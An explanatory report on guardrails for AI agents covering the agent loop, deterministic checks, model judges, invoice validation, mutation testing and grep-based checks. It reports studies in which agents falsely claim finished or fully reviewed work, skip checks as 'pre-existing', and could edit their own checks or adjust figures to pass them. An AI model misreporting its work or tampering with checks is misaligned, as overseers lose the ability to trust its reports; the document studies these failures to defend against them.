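# Guardrails and Test Criteria for AI Agents in Professional Work: Automatic Checks, Text Search and Human Review

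## AI agents at work and the checks placed around them

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It receives a task, calls tools such as a file editor or a web search, reads the results, and continues until it marks the task as finished. Programmers give agents entire tasks, as do some lawyers, consultants, accountants and researchers.

People who delegate in this way usually put controls around the agent. A guardrail is any control that steers, blocks or corrects an agent's actions or output. Test criteria are the stated conditions that work must meet before anyone accepts it. A validator is a program, another model or a person that applies these conditions and accepts or rejects the work. The harness is everything around the model that makes it an agent, including its tools, instructions, permissions and checks.

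Most of the measured evidence on these controls comes from programming, where a computer can test the finished product by running it. A legal memo or an audit file cannot be tested this way, so results from software can be applied to other professions only with caution.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions, a list of available tools and a description of the working environment. It sends this prompt to the model, which returns either a tool call or a message for the user. If the model calls a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again.

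If a user wants an architecture diagram added to a project's README file, the model may first request a command that prints the file, then another that edits it. A single turn can include hundreds of such calls. The turn ends when the model stops requesting tools and writes a message, for instance that it has added the diagram.

The loop Bolin describes does not compare that message with the file. Control returns to the user when the model produces a closing message, whatever the state of the work. A harness can add a comparison. In *My AI Adoption Journey*, the software developer Mitchell Hashimoto (2026) reported that, in his own programming, an agent with a way to verify its work fixes its own mistakes more often than not.

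### The agent's report as evidence

Agents' closing messages are wrong often enough to matter. For *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 work reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents and compared their claims with the record of what each agent had done. In 162 reports (37.24%), they found at least one claim that was false or went further than the record supported. They did not label a claim unfaithful merely because no test backed it, and they left claims unresolved where evidence was missing. One author assigned the labels and another verified them, so the results still depend on human judgement.

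An agent can do real work and still report the outcome falsely. In one session, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". The user had asked it to update a particular pull request (a proposal to merge changes into a project), but it had pushed to a different branch from the one the pull request tracked. In another session, the agent pushed a fix and described the live service as "deployed and healthy", when the service was healthy but still running the older version.

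Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested the same weakness under controlled conditions. They gave twelve models file-review jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs, and asked each agent to state how it had scoped its review. The models could take in all the files for a job at once, but in 67.9% of 1,140 runs the agent left at least one required file unread. This was under a lenient rule that counted a file as read if a single distinctive line from it had reached the model. In 80.4% of the reports on these incomplete reviews, the agent misleadingly claimed full coverage or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file.

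These percentages come from only five scenarios and should not be read as rates for agent work in general. The researchers designed the scenarios to make it hard for agents to be thorough, partly because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. It is also unclear why agents overstate their work. Smyth and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training may reward reports that look complete, since an evaluator who reads only a convincing summary cannot tell whether the agent did the work.

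A third set of figures comes from simulated customer service, where a database shows whether a refund or booking exists. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 runs and found 616 in which the agent failed the task but claimed to have completed it. These were about 6% of all runs but 36% of failed runs, and the second figure matters more to anyone who hopes to spot failures by reading closing messages. False claims of success made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where a simulated customer could independently verify the result. Advani considers independent verification a promising defence, but notes that isolating the cause would require more settings of this kind.

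A reviewer can still use the agent's account to see what the agent claims to have changed and therefore where to look. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), an experiment on agents' reports of their own progress, supports the limited rule that such a report helps with diagnosis, but nobody should rely on it alone where the harness can establish the same fact from events it records itself.

### Three kinds of validator

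Anyone who does not want to rely on an agent's own account of its work can use deterministic checks, model judges or human reviewers. A deterministic check is a program that always gives the same verdict on the same input. A type checker, for example, verifies that a program does not use one kind of data where it needs another, such as text in place of a number. A model judge is a language model asked to assess an output, often against a written rubric, a practice also called "LLM-as-judge". *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, compares code, models and people as graders for agents under development. Much the same trade-offs apply when these graders check live work.

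| Validator | Cost and speed | Repeatability | What it can judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic check | Cheap; often milliseconds to seconds | Same input, same verdict | Conditions that someone can state exactly, such as whether a record exists or a test passes |
| Model judge | Slower and more expensive than code | The verdict can differ between runs | Open-ended qualities such as tone, clarity or coverage, once people have calibrated it |
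| Person | Slow and expensive | Experts can disagree | Nuance, context and professional standards; people also supply the reference for calibrating model judges |

Real checks do not always fit the table. Some test suites contain "flaky" tests, which fail on one run and pass on the next with no change to the code. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) describes a product of about a million lines that agents built at OpenAI, and mentions that his team often handled such failures by rerunning the tests. Model judges have weaknesses besides inconsistency. For example, Advani measured their tendency to take confident closing language as a sign of success.

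*AI Evals*, hamel.dev's guide to evaluating AI products, points out that the choice of validator depends on the failure one wants to catch. In its example, an agent that cancels orders must pick the right order and wait for the cancellation to succeed before telling the customer. A program can check the log of tool calls to see whether the agent waited, but a model judge or a person should assess whether the reply suited a frustrated customer. Anthropic's sample checks for a refund agent follow a similar division. Code verifies that the refund has gone through and that the amount is under a limit, and a model judge assesses whether the agent showed empathy and explained the outcome clearly.

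### Oracles, errors and gates

A test needs an oracle, a source of the right answer to compare results against. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent writes that it has booked a flight, and the oracle is the airline's database, which shows whether the reservation exists. For a legal summary, the oracle might be an experienced lawyer's reading of the documents, which takes longer to obtain and is easier to dispute.

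Validators make two kinds of error. In a false acceptance, a check passes defective work. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that rebuilt a software plugin and ran a start-up test on it. The plugin passed in 19 milliseconds, but the test used a stand-in for the real program, and the plugin hung as soon as the user tried it. In a false alarm, a check rejects sound work. Anthropic describes a task that asks for a script without specifying where to save it, while the tests check only one location. An agent that saves a correct script elsewhere fails.

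A gate is a point in a workflow that work cannot pass until a check succeeds. For example, a script might stop anyone from saving changes to a project while any test is failing. False alarms do more harm at a gate, because a mistaken rejection halts the work. One gate in *The Unreliable Progress Bar* relied on markers in the agent's own progress reports. It ended 22.7% of runs because a marker was missing and only 1.6% because the agent had claimed completion too early. These runs were unfinished when the gate ended them.

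How many gates a team needs depends partly on the later consequences of a mistake. Lopopolo's team kept blocking gates to a minimum, reasoning that its agents produced changes far faster than people could attend to them, so waiting would do more harm than correcting mistakes afterwards. He adds that this would be irresponsible where throughput is low. It would also be hard to defend for a court filing, which the author cannot simply correct the next day.

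### Permissions and sandboxes

Some guardrails limit the damage an agent can do but don't check the quality of its work. Permissions determine which actions an agent may take and which need a person's approval. A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files and network connections the agent can reach. An agent confined to one folder can still put a wrong figure in a spreadsheet there. Smyth and colleagues ran all the agents they tested in isolated containers with restricted internet access, and misleading reports were still common. Checking the work doesn't replace these restrictions, because an agent can delete a client's records while producing an accurate report.

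The same mechanism can both check quality and limit damage. Addy Osmani's essay *Agent Harness Engineering* (2026) describes hooks, which are scripts that the harness runs at fixed points, such as before a tool call or after an edit. One hook may run the type checker and return any errors to the agent. Another may block a command that deletes files, or require approval before the agent publishes its changes.

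This kind of protection can also cover less than a user assumes. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the command-line tool that Codex supplies, so external tools that the user connects must enforce their own guardrails.

### Guides and sensors

The work of building and improving such controls got the name "harness engineering" in February 2026, when Hashimoto used it for his habit of engineering a lasting fix each time an agent made a mistake. Six days later, Lopopolo used the phrase in the title of a post. In *Harness Engineering*, a memo from the same month, Böckeler (2026) suggested that the phrase may have been an afterthought inspired by Hashimoto. Osmani's essay instead credits Viv Trivedy with coining the term.

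Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, followed her memo in April with a fuller scheme in *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026). She divides controls into guides, which act before the agent does and raise the chance of a good first attempt, and sensors, which act afterwards and give the agent feedback it can use to correct itself. She also separates computational controls, which are deterministic programs, from inferential ones, which rely on a model's judgement.

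| | Computational | Inferential |
|---|---|---|
| Guide (before the agent acts) | A script that sets up a new project; a tool that applies ready-made code changes | Coding conventions in an instruction file such as AGENTS.md, a text file that tells an agent how to work in a project |
| Sensor (after the agent acts) | Type checkers; tests; linters, which scan code for breaches of set rules | Code review by a model |

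Böckeler argues for using guides and sensors together, because an agent with only sensors keeps making and correcting the same mistakes, and without sensors nobody finds out whether the guides worked. Sensors can also give the agent guidance. For example, Lopopolo's team had Codex generate custom linters with repair instructions in their error messages. In Böckeler's scheme, fast checks run before a change is merged into the main codebase, and slower ones can run afterwards. Human review is another sensor, and people are also responsible for improving the guides and sensors when a problem keeps recurring.

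To judge how far these controls should increase a developer's trust, she also went through her earlier list of common agent failures. In her assessment, computational sensors reliably catch structural faults: duplicate code, excessive complexity, missing test coverage, breaches of the intended architecture and style violations. Models can partly deal with faults that require an understanding of meaning, such as two differently written pieces of code that do the same thing, or a brute-force fix. But using models this way is expensive and the results are uncertain, so she would not run them on every change.

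Neither kind reliably catches some of the more damaging failures. Her examples are an agent that misdiagnoses the problem, adds features nobody needs or misunderstands its instructions. She writes that sensors will sometimes catch these, but too rarely to justify less supervision. This is one experienced practitioner's judgement, not a measurement, though the cases that Yang and colleagues collected include similar failures. In one, an agent was asked to provide a dropdown menu on a web page. It changed a form, its code passed the build (the step that turns source code into a runnable program), and it reported that all changes were in place. But the page used separate controls for adding and editing entries, and those still had plain text boxes. The build succeeded because the code was sound, even though the agent had changed the wrong part of the page.

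Böckeler considers functional behaviour, meaning whether the software does what its users need, the least solved part of the scheme. Most people she sees giving agents high autonomy write a specification, check that the tests pass, and then try the product by hand. She thinks this places too much faith in the tests, since an agent often wrote those too. In February she had already remarked that Lopopolo's account dealt with internal quality but included no verification of functionality. No sensor, however good, can establish that the result is correct if the person who set the task never stated clearly what they wanted.

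## How a requirement becomes an automatic check

Suppose a firm asks an agent to read incoming invoices and enter them correctly in its ledger. No program can test for "correctly", so someone first has to break the word down into conditions a program can evaluate, such as "the total equals the net amount plus the tax". Each condition covers only part of what the firm wanted.

Models do not make this translation reliably. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on specifying and verifying agents' plans and concluded that specification was the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language kept the intended meaning. A planning language is more demanding than a rule about invoices, and the reviewers give most of their main findings the lowest rating for certainty.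 Still, a simple check can go wrong in the same way, running without errors but testing the wrong thing.

### Checking an invoice entry

An invoice shows a net amount of 1,200.00, tax of 240.00 (20%) and a total of 1,440.00. The agent copies the net amount and the tax correctly but swaps two digits in the total and writes 1,404.00.

A schema check passes this entry. A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields a record must have and the kind of value each may hold, and 1,404.00 is a valid amount in the right field. An arithmetic check adds 1,200.00 and 240.00, compares the result with the recorded total, and rejects the entry because it is 36.00 short. (The difference is divisible by nine, which bookkeepers take as a hint that someone has swapped two digits.)

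Electronic invoicing standards contain both sorts of rule. bis.beast.se's *cbc:TaxInclusiveAmount* describes the field for the total including value added tax (VAT) in Peppol, a set of specifications for exchanging invoices electronically. The total must be present, have no more than two decimals, and equal the total without VAT plus the VAT. The agent's 1,404.00 meets the first two requirements but not the third. Peppol's *BR-CO-15*, the official page for the arithmetic rule, flags a breach as "fatal" and includes the executable test, which rounds the sum to two decimals before comparing. Many other rules only require something to be present. For example, Nemhandel, the Danish e-invoicing system, requires a postal address for the seller, but a wrong address also satisfies that rule.

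Arithmetic rules need to allow for rounding. The rule in *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) adds a separate round-off amount to the sum. *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents* (Hemmer, Coustaty and colleagues, 2025) accepted any total within 0.5% of the expected figure. On this invoice the tolerance is about 7.20 either way, so that rule would reject a total of 1,404.00 but accept 1,445.00.

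A failed sum check also doesn't show who made the mistake. Hemmer and colleagues had an annotator correct the labels for two collections of receipts, but 3.5% of the documents in one and 4.5% in the other still broke at least one rule. The most common cause was confusion between commas and periods in numbers, but some receipts had wrong arithmetic printed on them. An agent that copies such a receipt accurately will fail the check.

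An entry can pass the sum check and still contain wrong amounts. An entry with a net amount of 1,170.00, tax of 234.00 and a total of 1,404.00 adds up, and the tax is exactly 20%, yet all three amounts are wrong. To catch this, a program has to compare the entry with the invoice. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a check that searches for each extracted amount in the original document, preferably near a label such as "Total:" or "Amount Due:", so that a number taken from the wrong place scores lower.

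To measure what each kind of check adds, Hemmer and colleagues had a model extract data from receipts and then applied three filters: correct format, presence of every value in the scanned text, and consistent arithmetic. In one collection, every document passed the format filter, 83% also passed the text filter, and 44% passed all three. Of the documents that passed all three, only 4.5% had every field right. One reason was that the program filled in missing totals from the line items, or skipped a rule if a value was missing, so a model that extracted very little could pass easily. Requiring certain fields to be filled would catch some of these cases.

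That experiment used small models from 2024. Passing the check gives much stronger assurance when the extractor is good. After the researchers trained a model on correctly labelled receipts from the same collection, 83.5% of the documents that passed were fully correct.

### The wrong supplier

Suppose the invoice names both the seller and the haulage firm that delivered the goods. The agent gets every amount right but records the haulage firm as the supplier. The sums agree, and the recorded name does appear on the invoice.

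| Check | Total of 1,404.00 | 1,170.00 + 234.00 = 1,404.00 | Right amounts, haulier as supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Arithmetic | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Values appear on the invoice | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Seller's VAT number looked up in the tax register | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The program can't detect this mistake from the entry alone, so it has to consult an outside record. The British government service *Check a UK VAT number* gives the name and address of the business that holds a VAT number. The *Check a UK VAT number API* from HMRC, the UK tax authority, lets software make the same query and can return a reference number as proof of the check. If the VAT number on the invoice belongs to the seller but the ledger lists the haulier, the name returned won't match the one in the ledger.

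A program can also test a VAT number without looking it up, because a formula determines its last two digits from the other seven. But *EM3058*, HMRC's guidance on false invoices, calls this the least reliable method. The check can confirm that a number has the right format, but not that any business currently holds it.

Lookups have gaps too. According to the same guidance, a registration less than 48 hours old may not be in the databases yet. The European Commission's *Check a VAT number (VIES)* explains that its search engine draws on national databases, which are sometimes unavailable and can lag behind changes. For data protection reasons, national authorities won't supply the name behind a number and will only confirm whether a given name matches it. A program that gets no answer from such a service should therefore hold the entry and try again, rather than pass or fail it.

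If the invoice prints VAT numbers for both the seller and the haulier, and the agent copies the haulier's name and number, the lookup will confirm the wrong company. To catch the error, the firm would need another outside record, such as its purchase order, or a person who knows who sold the goods.

### Checks that read without running

The same agent, or another, may write the software that processes the invoices. Some checks on such software examine its code or data without running it.

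Schema and type checks test the form of an answer. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* forces a model's answer to fit a schema, except in cases such as a refusal or an answer cut off for length. The developer can specify which fields must appear, the type of each value, which values from a list are allowed, and the range of a number. These constraints apply to one field at a time, so they can't require a total to equal a sum. OpenAI warns that the output can still contain mistakes, and that a model may invent values if the input is unrelated to the schema. The feature also requires every field to be present, although the developer can allow an empty value. Without that option, the model has to enter a VAT number even for a supplier that doesn't have one.

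A type checker has a similar limit. It will accept a line of code that subtracts the tax from the net amount, since both are numbers.

Linters and structural rules check how code is written and arranged. In *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026), Böckeler describes rebuilding an internal analytics dashboard with agents, giving them almost no written guidance on code quality, to see how far such checks would go. She found that the most useful limits were on the length of files and functions, the number of inputs to a function, and the number of separate paths through the code. Her linter had all of these off by default, so she had to switch them on.

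Böckeler also had an agent write rules about which parts of the program could use which others. One rule prevented code that fetched data from outside services from depending on the code that coordinated the work. The agent broke these rules a handful of times, then corrected itself when it received the error. In the invoice program, a similar rule could allow only the module containing the arithmetic check to write to the ledger. That would stop an agent from writing new code that bypasses the check, but it would not show that the check is correct. Böckeler notes that tools enforcing such rules can only use what is visible in imports, file names and folders. Exact text search can also enforce some simple rules of this kind.

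Rules like these can move a problem elsewhere. Böckeler's length limits led the agent to break code into smaller pieces, which was often useful. But in the web pages, the agent also produced long chains of small components that passed more and more values to one another. She also worries that a clean linter result could give a false sense of security.

### Checks that run the program

An example-based test gives the program one fixed input and compares the output with an answer worked out beforehand. For the invoice program, the input might be a net amount of 1,200.00 at 20%, and the expected total 1,440.00. The test catches any change that breaks this case. It does not check a reduced rate of 5%, so a program that applied 20% to everything would pass.

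A property-based test checks a rule on many generated inputs. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) lists its three parts as a property, a generator of valid inputs, and an oracle. The property here might be that the recorded total equals the net amount plus the tax. The generator would produce hundreds of invoices with different rates, numbers of lines and awkward amounts such as one penny, and the oracle would check whether each result satisfies the property.

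Both the property and the generator can leave gaps. If the generator never produces a credit note, which has negative amounts, the test will not check how the program handles one. A program that recorded every amount as zero would satisfy the property, because zero plus zero is zero. A second property, that reading an entry back gives the original amounts, would catch this.

When a property-based test fails, the property may be wrong, rather than the code. Maaz and DeVoe (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, built an agent that infers properties from Python code and its documentation, tests them and reports bugs. On manual review, 56% of its reports described valid bugs. Naziri and colleagues filed 180 reports on programs that included databases and compilers. Of these, 44 duplicated earlier reports by other people, and maintainers have confirmed 65 of the rest. Telling an agent to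 use property-based testing does not always help. In *PBT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 100 problems with planted bugs, a prompt to write property-based tests changed the share of bugs found by between −8 and +42 percentage points, depending on the model.

When nobody has worked out the right answers but another program does the same job, a differential test can run both programs on the same inputs and compare their outputs. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) explains that if two programs that should follow the same specification disagree, at least one of them has a bug. A firm replacing its old invoice software could run both versions on last year's invoices and look at every difference. When agents write a new compiler, an established one such as GCC can serve as the comparison.

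*DIFUZZI* (2026) automates the procedure for small programs. It uses a model to write an input generator, runs a reference program and a candidate on each generated input, and compares the outputs. This can find differences that no one thought to look for. But if the old invoice software rounds tax incorrectly and the new one has the same error, the outputs match and the test passes.

A regression test checks that something that already worked still works. Once someone has fixed the fault behind the 1,404.00 entry, they can keep that invoice as a permanent test, so that the same fault can't return unnoticed. When an old test fails, Böckeler writes, the developer has to ask whether the change broke something by accident or was meant to alter that behaviour, in which case the test should change too. An agent has to decide this too and may get it wrong. A regression test can also preserve a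 mistake if the program was already wrong when someone recorded its output as the expected answer.

### Testing the tests

A weak test suite can pass just as a strong one does. Many teams look at coverage, the share of the code that runs during the tests. *Guardrails for Agentic Development* describes its author's tool, which prevents coverage from falling and posts a report that the agent can act on. Coverage reveals code that no test runs, but as *MIST-RL* (2026) points out, it does not guarantee that the tests check the results.

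Mutation testing directly checks whether tests catch faults. A tool plants small faults in a working program, usually one at a time, and runs the tests on each altered copy, called a mutant. A test "kills" a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the altered one. In the invoice program, the tool might change "net + tax" to "net − tax". A test that expects 1,440.00 now gets 960.00 and fails, so it kills the mutant. A test that only checks that the program created an entry still passes, so the mutant survives.

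Some planted faults make no difference. Changing "net + tax" to "tax + net" gives the same total, so no test could detect it. Testers call such a mutant equivalent and leave it out of the calculation:

Mutation score = deliberate faults detected ÷ non-equivalent faults planted

Suppose a tool plants 44 faults, or mutants, 4 of them equivalent, and the tests detect 30. *AgentAssay* (2026) excludes equivalent mutants, so the score is 30 out of 40, or 75%. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) divides by all the mutants generated, which gives 30 out of 44, or 68%. The second score is easier to calculate because no program can identify equivalent mutants in every case. Anyone comparing two scores should first check how each was calculated.

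Böckeler's dashboard shows how far coverage and mutation testing can diverge. She had let the agent write all the tests, with little oversight beyond trying the application by hand and watching coverage. One file had 100% statement coverage (every statement ran during the tests), but the tests missed 13 planted faults. The file had no tests of its own, and a large test of the whole application ran its code without checking what that code produced.

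*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, gave agents written specifications for 165 open-source applications and asked for a complete test suite for each, without showing them the program. The researchers prepared an average of 74 mutants per application and counted a test as valid if it passed on the real application. For the best agent, running Claude Opus 5, 96.1% of tests were valid, but its suites killed only 55.5% of the mutants. GPT-6 Astra reached 50.1%, and the other four models stayed below 40%.

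One specification required a command to accept several file paths, and a mutant (a deliberately faulty version of the program) ignored every path after the first. The Opus agent's test supplied two paths and caught the fault. GPT-5.6 Sol's test was valid but supplied only one path, so it missed the fault. Sol's test suites were also about a fifth of the size of the reference suites.

These mutants were unusually hard to detect. Each broke a single requirement, and 73% were detected by exactly one reference test. A score of 55.5% here is therefore not comparable with the same score from a tool that plants simple faults, such as a changed plus sign. *Ockhamareto* (2026) cites earlier research that found a strong relationship between mutation scores and the detection of real faults.

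Even a perfect score can't show that the expected answers are right. If the tests for the invoice program wrongly use a tax rate of 25%, they can kill every mutant of a program with the same error. Böckeler treats this as a separate and much harder problem. Mutation testing also takes a lot of computation, since the tests have to run again for each fault, and she started it by hand.

### The correction loop

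A check is more useful if the agent can act on the result. With the invoice entry, the loop works as follows:

1. The agent writes the entry, and the harness runs the checks.
2. If a check fails, the harness returns a short message that identifies the fault and explains how to repair it.
3. The agent changes the entry, and the harness runs all the checks again, because a repair can break something that was right before.
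4. If the entry still fails after a set number of attempts, the harness stops the agent.
5. A person receives the invoice, the latest entry, the failed check and a record of what the agent tried.

For the total of 1,404.00, a better message than "validation failed" would be: "Total 1,404.00 does not equal net 1,200.00 plus tax 240.00. Read the total on the invoice again. If the invoice shows 1,404.00, leave the amounts unchanged and flag the entry." The last instruction matters because the agent could otherwise pass the arithmetic check by changing the net amount and the tax.

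Böckeler saw some evidence that the wording of linter messages makes a difference. Hers allowed the agent to ignore a warning if it gave a reason, or to raise a limit slightly if rewriting the code made no sense. The agent often raised the complexity limit, and she later found that this was the only limit for which she had written no guidance. When she pressed the agent, it suggested good ways to simplify the code. This is one developer's observation without a comparison group. She also found the list of exceptions a good place to start her own review.

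The limit on attempts prevents an agent from working indefinitely on something it can't fix. *DIFUZZI* gives the model three attempts to write the input generator. The tool runs each version on 100 random byte sequences, and if any check fails, it returns the error messages and failing examples to the model. If the third attempt also fails, the tool reports the remaining failures and stops without giving a result.

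More attempts also give a wrong answer more chances to pass. Hemmer and colleagues drew 16 answers for each receipt instead of one, with no messages to the model between attempts, and kept an answer that passed their filters. In one collection, the share of receipts with a passing answer rose from 44% to 83%, but the accepted answers were no more accurate. Only 3.6% of them were completely right, compared with 4.5% when the model gave a single answer. Very few were completely right in either case, so the small fall means little.

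The person who takes over may find that the check was wrong. For example, an invoice with some items taxed at 20% and others at 5% would fail a rule that requires tax to equal 20% of the whole net amount. Changing the rule to calculate tax line by line fixes this. Lopopolo's team did something similar with code, turning review comments and user-reported bugs into documentation or tools. If the documentation did not have enough effect, the team wrote the rule into a program.

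### Where the checks run

A check can run at several points between the agent's first edit and the finished product. Earlier checks give faster feedback, and later ones are usually harder for the agent to avoid.

| Where | What can run there | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| After each edit | Type checker, linter, quick tests; for invoices, schema and arithmetic | If only an instruction calls for the check, the agent may not run it |
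| Before a commit, which saves a set of changes to the project's history | The same checks, the tests, and a search for passwords left in the code | Someone with control of the machine can bypass the check |
| On a server, before or after a merge | The same checks again, on a clean machine | The agent may be able to edit the files that define the checks |
| On a schedule | Slower reviews, such as a search for outdated components | Faults remain until the next run |
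| In production, while people use the product | Monitoring for errors; for invoices, comparison with bank and supplier statements | The fault has already had an effect |

*GenAI-based development platform* (2026) describes the software architect Chris Richardson's own setup and explains why he repeats checks. He first gave his agent, Claude Code, a checklist to follow before each commit. It included a linter, a type checker, test coverage, and a code-quality tool on which every modified file had to score 10. But the agent did not follow instructions consistently. It often tried to justify leaving a problem alone, for instance by calling it "pre-existing".

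Richardson therefore added a script that runs automatically before each commit in Git, the program that records versions of the code. The script runs the tests and repeats most of the checklist, whether or not the agent has followed it. He left out the search for unused code because a script can't interpret the results. Whenever the agent uploads changes, a server runs the tests and several of the other checks again. Finally, the code-quality tool reviews each pull request, and a score below 10 can block the merge. Richardson reports that this last check now rarely fails, because the script before the commit almost always catches the problem earlier.

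Repeating the checks only helps if the agent cannot change the later ones. An agent that can edit the server's configuration could remove a failing test from the list. Richardson writes that blocking the agent from changing those files adds another layer of protection. The invoice agent needs the same restriction. It can run the arithmetic check after each entry to correct its mistakes early, but the accounting system should run the check again before posting anything to the ledger, under rules the agent cannot edit.

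## Exact text search as a check

Few deterministic checks take less effort than a search for an exact piece of text. Programmers usually run it with grep, a command-line program. GNU (2023), the free software project behind a widely used version, explains in its manual that grep searches files for a pattern and prints each matching line. The pattern may be a fixed string, such as the name of a function, or a regular expression, which describes a set of strings, such as "INV-" followed by any six digits. Some coding agents have a similar tool built in; Claude Code's *Tools reference* lists one called Grep.

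Grep has two uses with agents. An agent can use it to find material, such as the part of a program that calculates tax. If the search returns nothing useful, the agent can try another word, and it can read the results before acting on them. A harness or a reviewer can also use grep to check finished work, for instance to see whether a quotation appears in its source. In a check, the search result determines whether the work passes, so a badly chosen pattern directly causes a false acceptance or a false alarm.

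### Match, no match and error

Besides printing lines, grep returns a number called an exit code, which a script can read. In GNU grep, the code is 0 if at least one line matched, 1 if none did, and 2 if an error occurred. Other versions may use higher numbers for errors. The POSIX Programmer's Manual's *grep* page says that POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, requires only a number above 1. Manpagez's *Exit Status* (2014), a copy of an older GNU manual, therefore recommends testing for any number above 1, not for exactly 2.

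What each code means for a check depends on whether the check expects to find something:

| Exit code | Search for an old name after a rename | Search for a quotation in its source |
|---|---|---|
| 0: at least one match | Fail: the old name is still there | Pass: the words are there |
| 1: no match | Pass, but only for the files searched | Fail, or refer to a person |
| 2 or higher: error | No verdict | No verdict |

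Suppose an agent working on the invoice program renames the function `add_tax` to `add_vat`, and a script then searches for the old name. The code is in the folder `src`, but a typo makes the script search `scr`, which doesn't exist, so grep returns 2, its exit status for an error. If the script checks only whether grep found the old name, it reports that the rename is complete, even though grep hasn't read any files.

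The same typing error in a quotation check would cause a false alarm, which someone would probably investigate. Misread errors do more harm when a check passes by finding nothing, as with a search for an old name or for passwords left in code. A safer script treats the three outcomes separately:

```
grep -rnwF -e 'add_tax' src
case $? in
  0) echo "FAIL: the old name is still there"; exit 1 ;;
  1) echo "PASS: no match in the files searched"; exit 0 ;;
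  *) echo "ERROR: the search did not finish"; exit 2 ;;
esac
```

Many scripts also stop at any exit code other than 0, so a successful rename check, where grep finds no match and returns 1, looks like a failure. A programmer may fix this by telling the script to ignore grep's exit code, but that hides real errors too. In quiet mode, which prints nothing, grep returns 0 when it finds a match, even if an error occurred. That 0 shows that the text is present somewhere, but not that grep could read every file.

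An agent that runs the search itself also needs to know whether the search failed or found nothing. Grep sends error messages to a separate output channel, so if the harness passes on only the normal output, the model can't tell the difference.

### Searching for an old name

In the script's grep command, `-r` searches a folder and everything below it, `-n` adds line numbers, `-w` matches only whole words, `-F` treats the pattern as a fixed string, and `-e` marks the text that follows as the pattern. Because grep counts the underscore as part of a word, `-w` prevents a different function called `add_tax_line` from triggering a false alarm. False alarms can still occur if the project's change log correctly records that `add_tax` is now `add_vat`, or if an unrelated part of the program has its own `add_tax`. Someone has to read these matches and either exclude the file or accept the exception.

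Exit code 1 shows only that the exact characters do not appear in the text that grep searched. The old name can survive in several places:

| Where the old name survives | Why the search misses it | What could find it |
|---|---|---|
| A name that the program builds while running, by joining "add_" to "tax" | The full name appears in no file | A test that runs that part of the program |
| Hidden folders and files that the project's settings exclude | Some search tools skip them by default | A search with these filters switched off |
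| Folders that the project reaches through a link | Recursive searches often do not follow links | An option that follows links |
| Settings files, database queries and web templates | The search covered only one file type, such as Python | A search of all file types |
| Word documents and compressed archives | The files do not store the words as plain text | Conversion to plain text before the search |
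| Another spelling, such as `addTax` | The characters differ | A separate search for each likely variant |
| Other projects that use the function | They are outside the folder | A search of those projects, or a test of the programs together |

A search tool may skip some folders to save time, which is easy to overlook. Many developers now use ripgrep, a newer program, in place of grep. According to its *User Guide*, ripgrep by default skips hidden files and folders, binary files, links, and anything listed in a project's `.gitignore` file, which lists what Git should not track. On GitHub, the instructions for a project's server checks are usually in a hidden folder called `.github`. If one of those checks still calls the renamed function by its old name, a default ripgrep search will miss the call and pass, but the server check will break. The `-u` option switches off the ignore rules, `-uu`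 also includes hidden files, and `-uuu` also includes binary files.

File-type filters leave similar gaps. The same guide gives the example of a shell script with no file extension. A search limited to shell files misses it because ripgrep identifies the type by the extension.

One way to test the search is to run it before the agent starts. If `add_tax` appears on 14 lines and the search finds only 9, the filters or the folder are wrong, and a later result of zero would not show that every occurrence is gone. This check takes one extra command and follows the same principle as planting a fault to test a test suite.

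Even when a search finds no remaining uses of the old name, the program may be broken because the agent mistyped the new name as `add_vta` in one place. A type checker or a test would usually catch that. Claude Code can also query a language server, which analyses the structure of code and can list references to a particular function. Unlike grep, a language server can distinguish two functions that share a name. But it works on code, so grep is still useful for finding mentions in documentation and settings files. Neither reliably finds names that the program builds while running.

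### Searching for a quotation

An agent writes a memo about a supply contract and states that the supplier must "notify the Customer of any delay within ten 'Business Days'". The text of the contract, extracted from a PDF, reads:

```
12.3 The Supplier shall notify the Cus-
tomer of any delay within ten “Business
Days” of becoming aware of it.
```

The quotation is accurate, but a direct search finds no match for three reasons. The quotation runs across a line break, and grep compares the pattern with one line at a time. The hyphen splits "Customer". The quotation marks also differ, and a fixed-string search needs identical bytes, while a computer stores curly and straight marks as different bytes.

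A script can remove these differences before it searches:

1. Delete each hyphen at the end of a line, together with the line break, so that "Cus-" and "tomer" become "Customer".
2. Replace every remaining line break, tab or run of spaces with one space.
3. Replace all quotation marks, whether curly or straight, single or double, with the same character.
4. Apply the same changes to the quotation from the memo, and confirm that it is not empty.
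5. Search the changed source for the changed quotation as a fixed string.

The order matters. If the script replaced line breaks first, the source would contain "Cus- tomer" and the match would fail.

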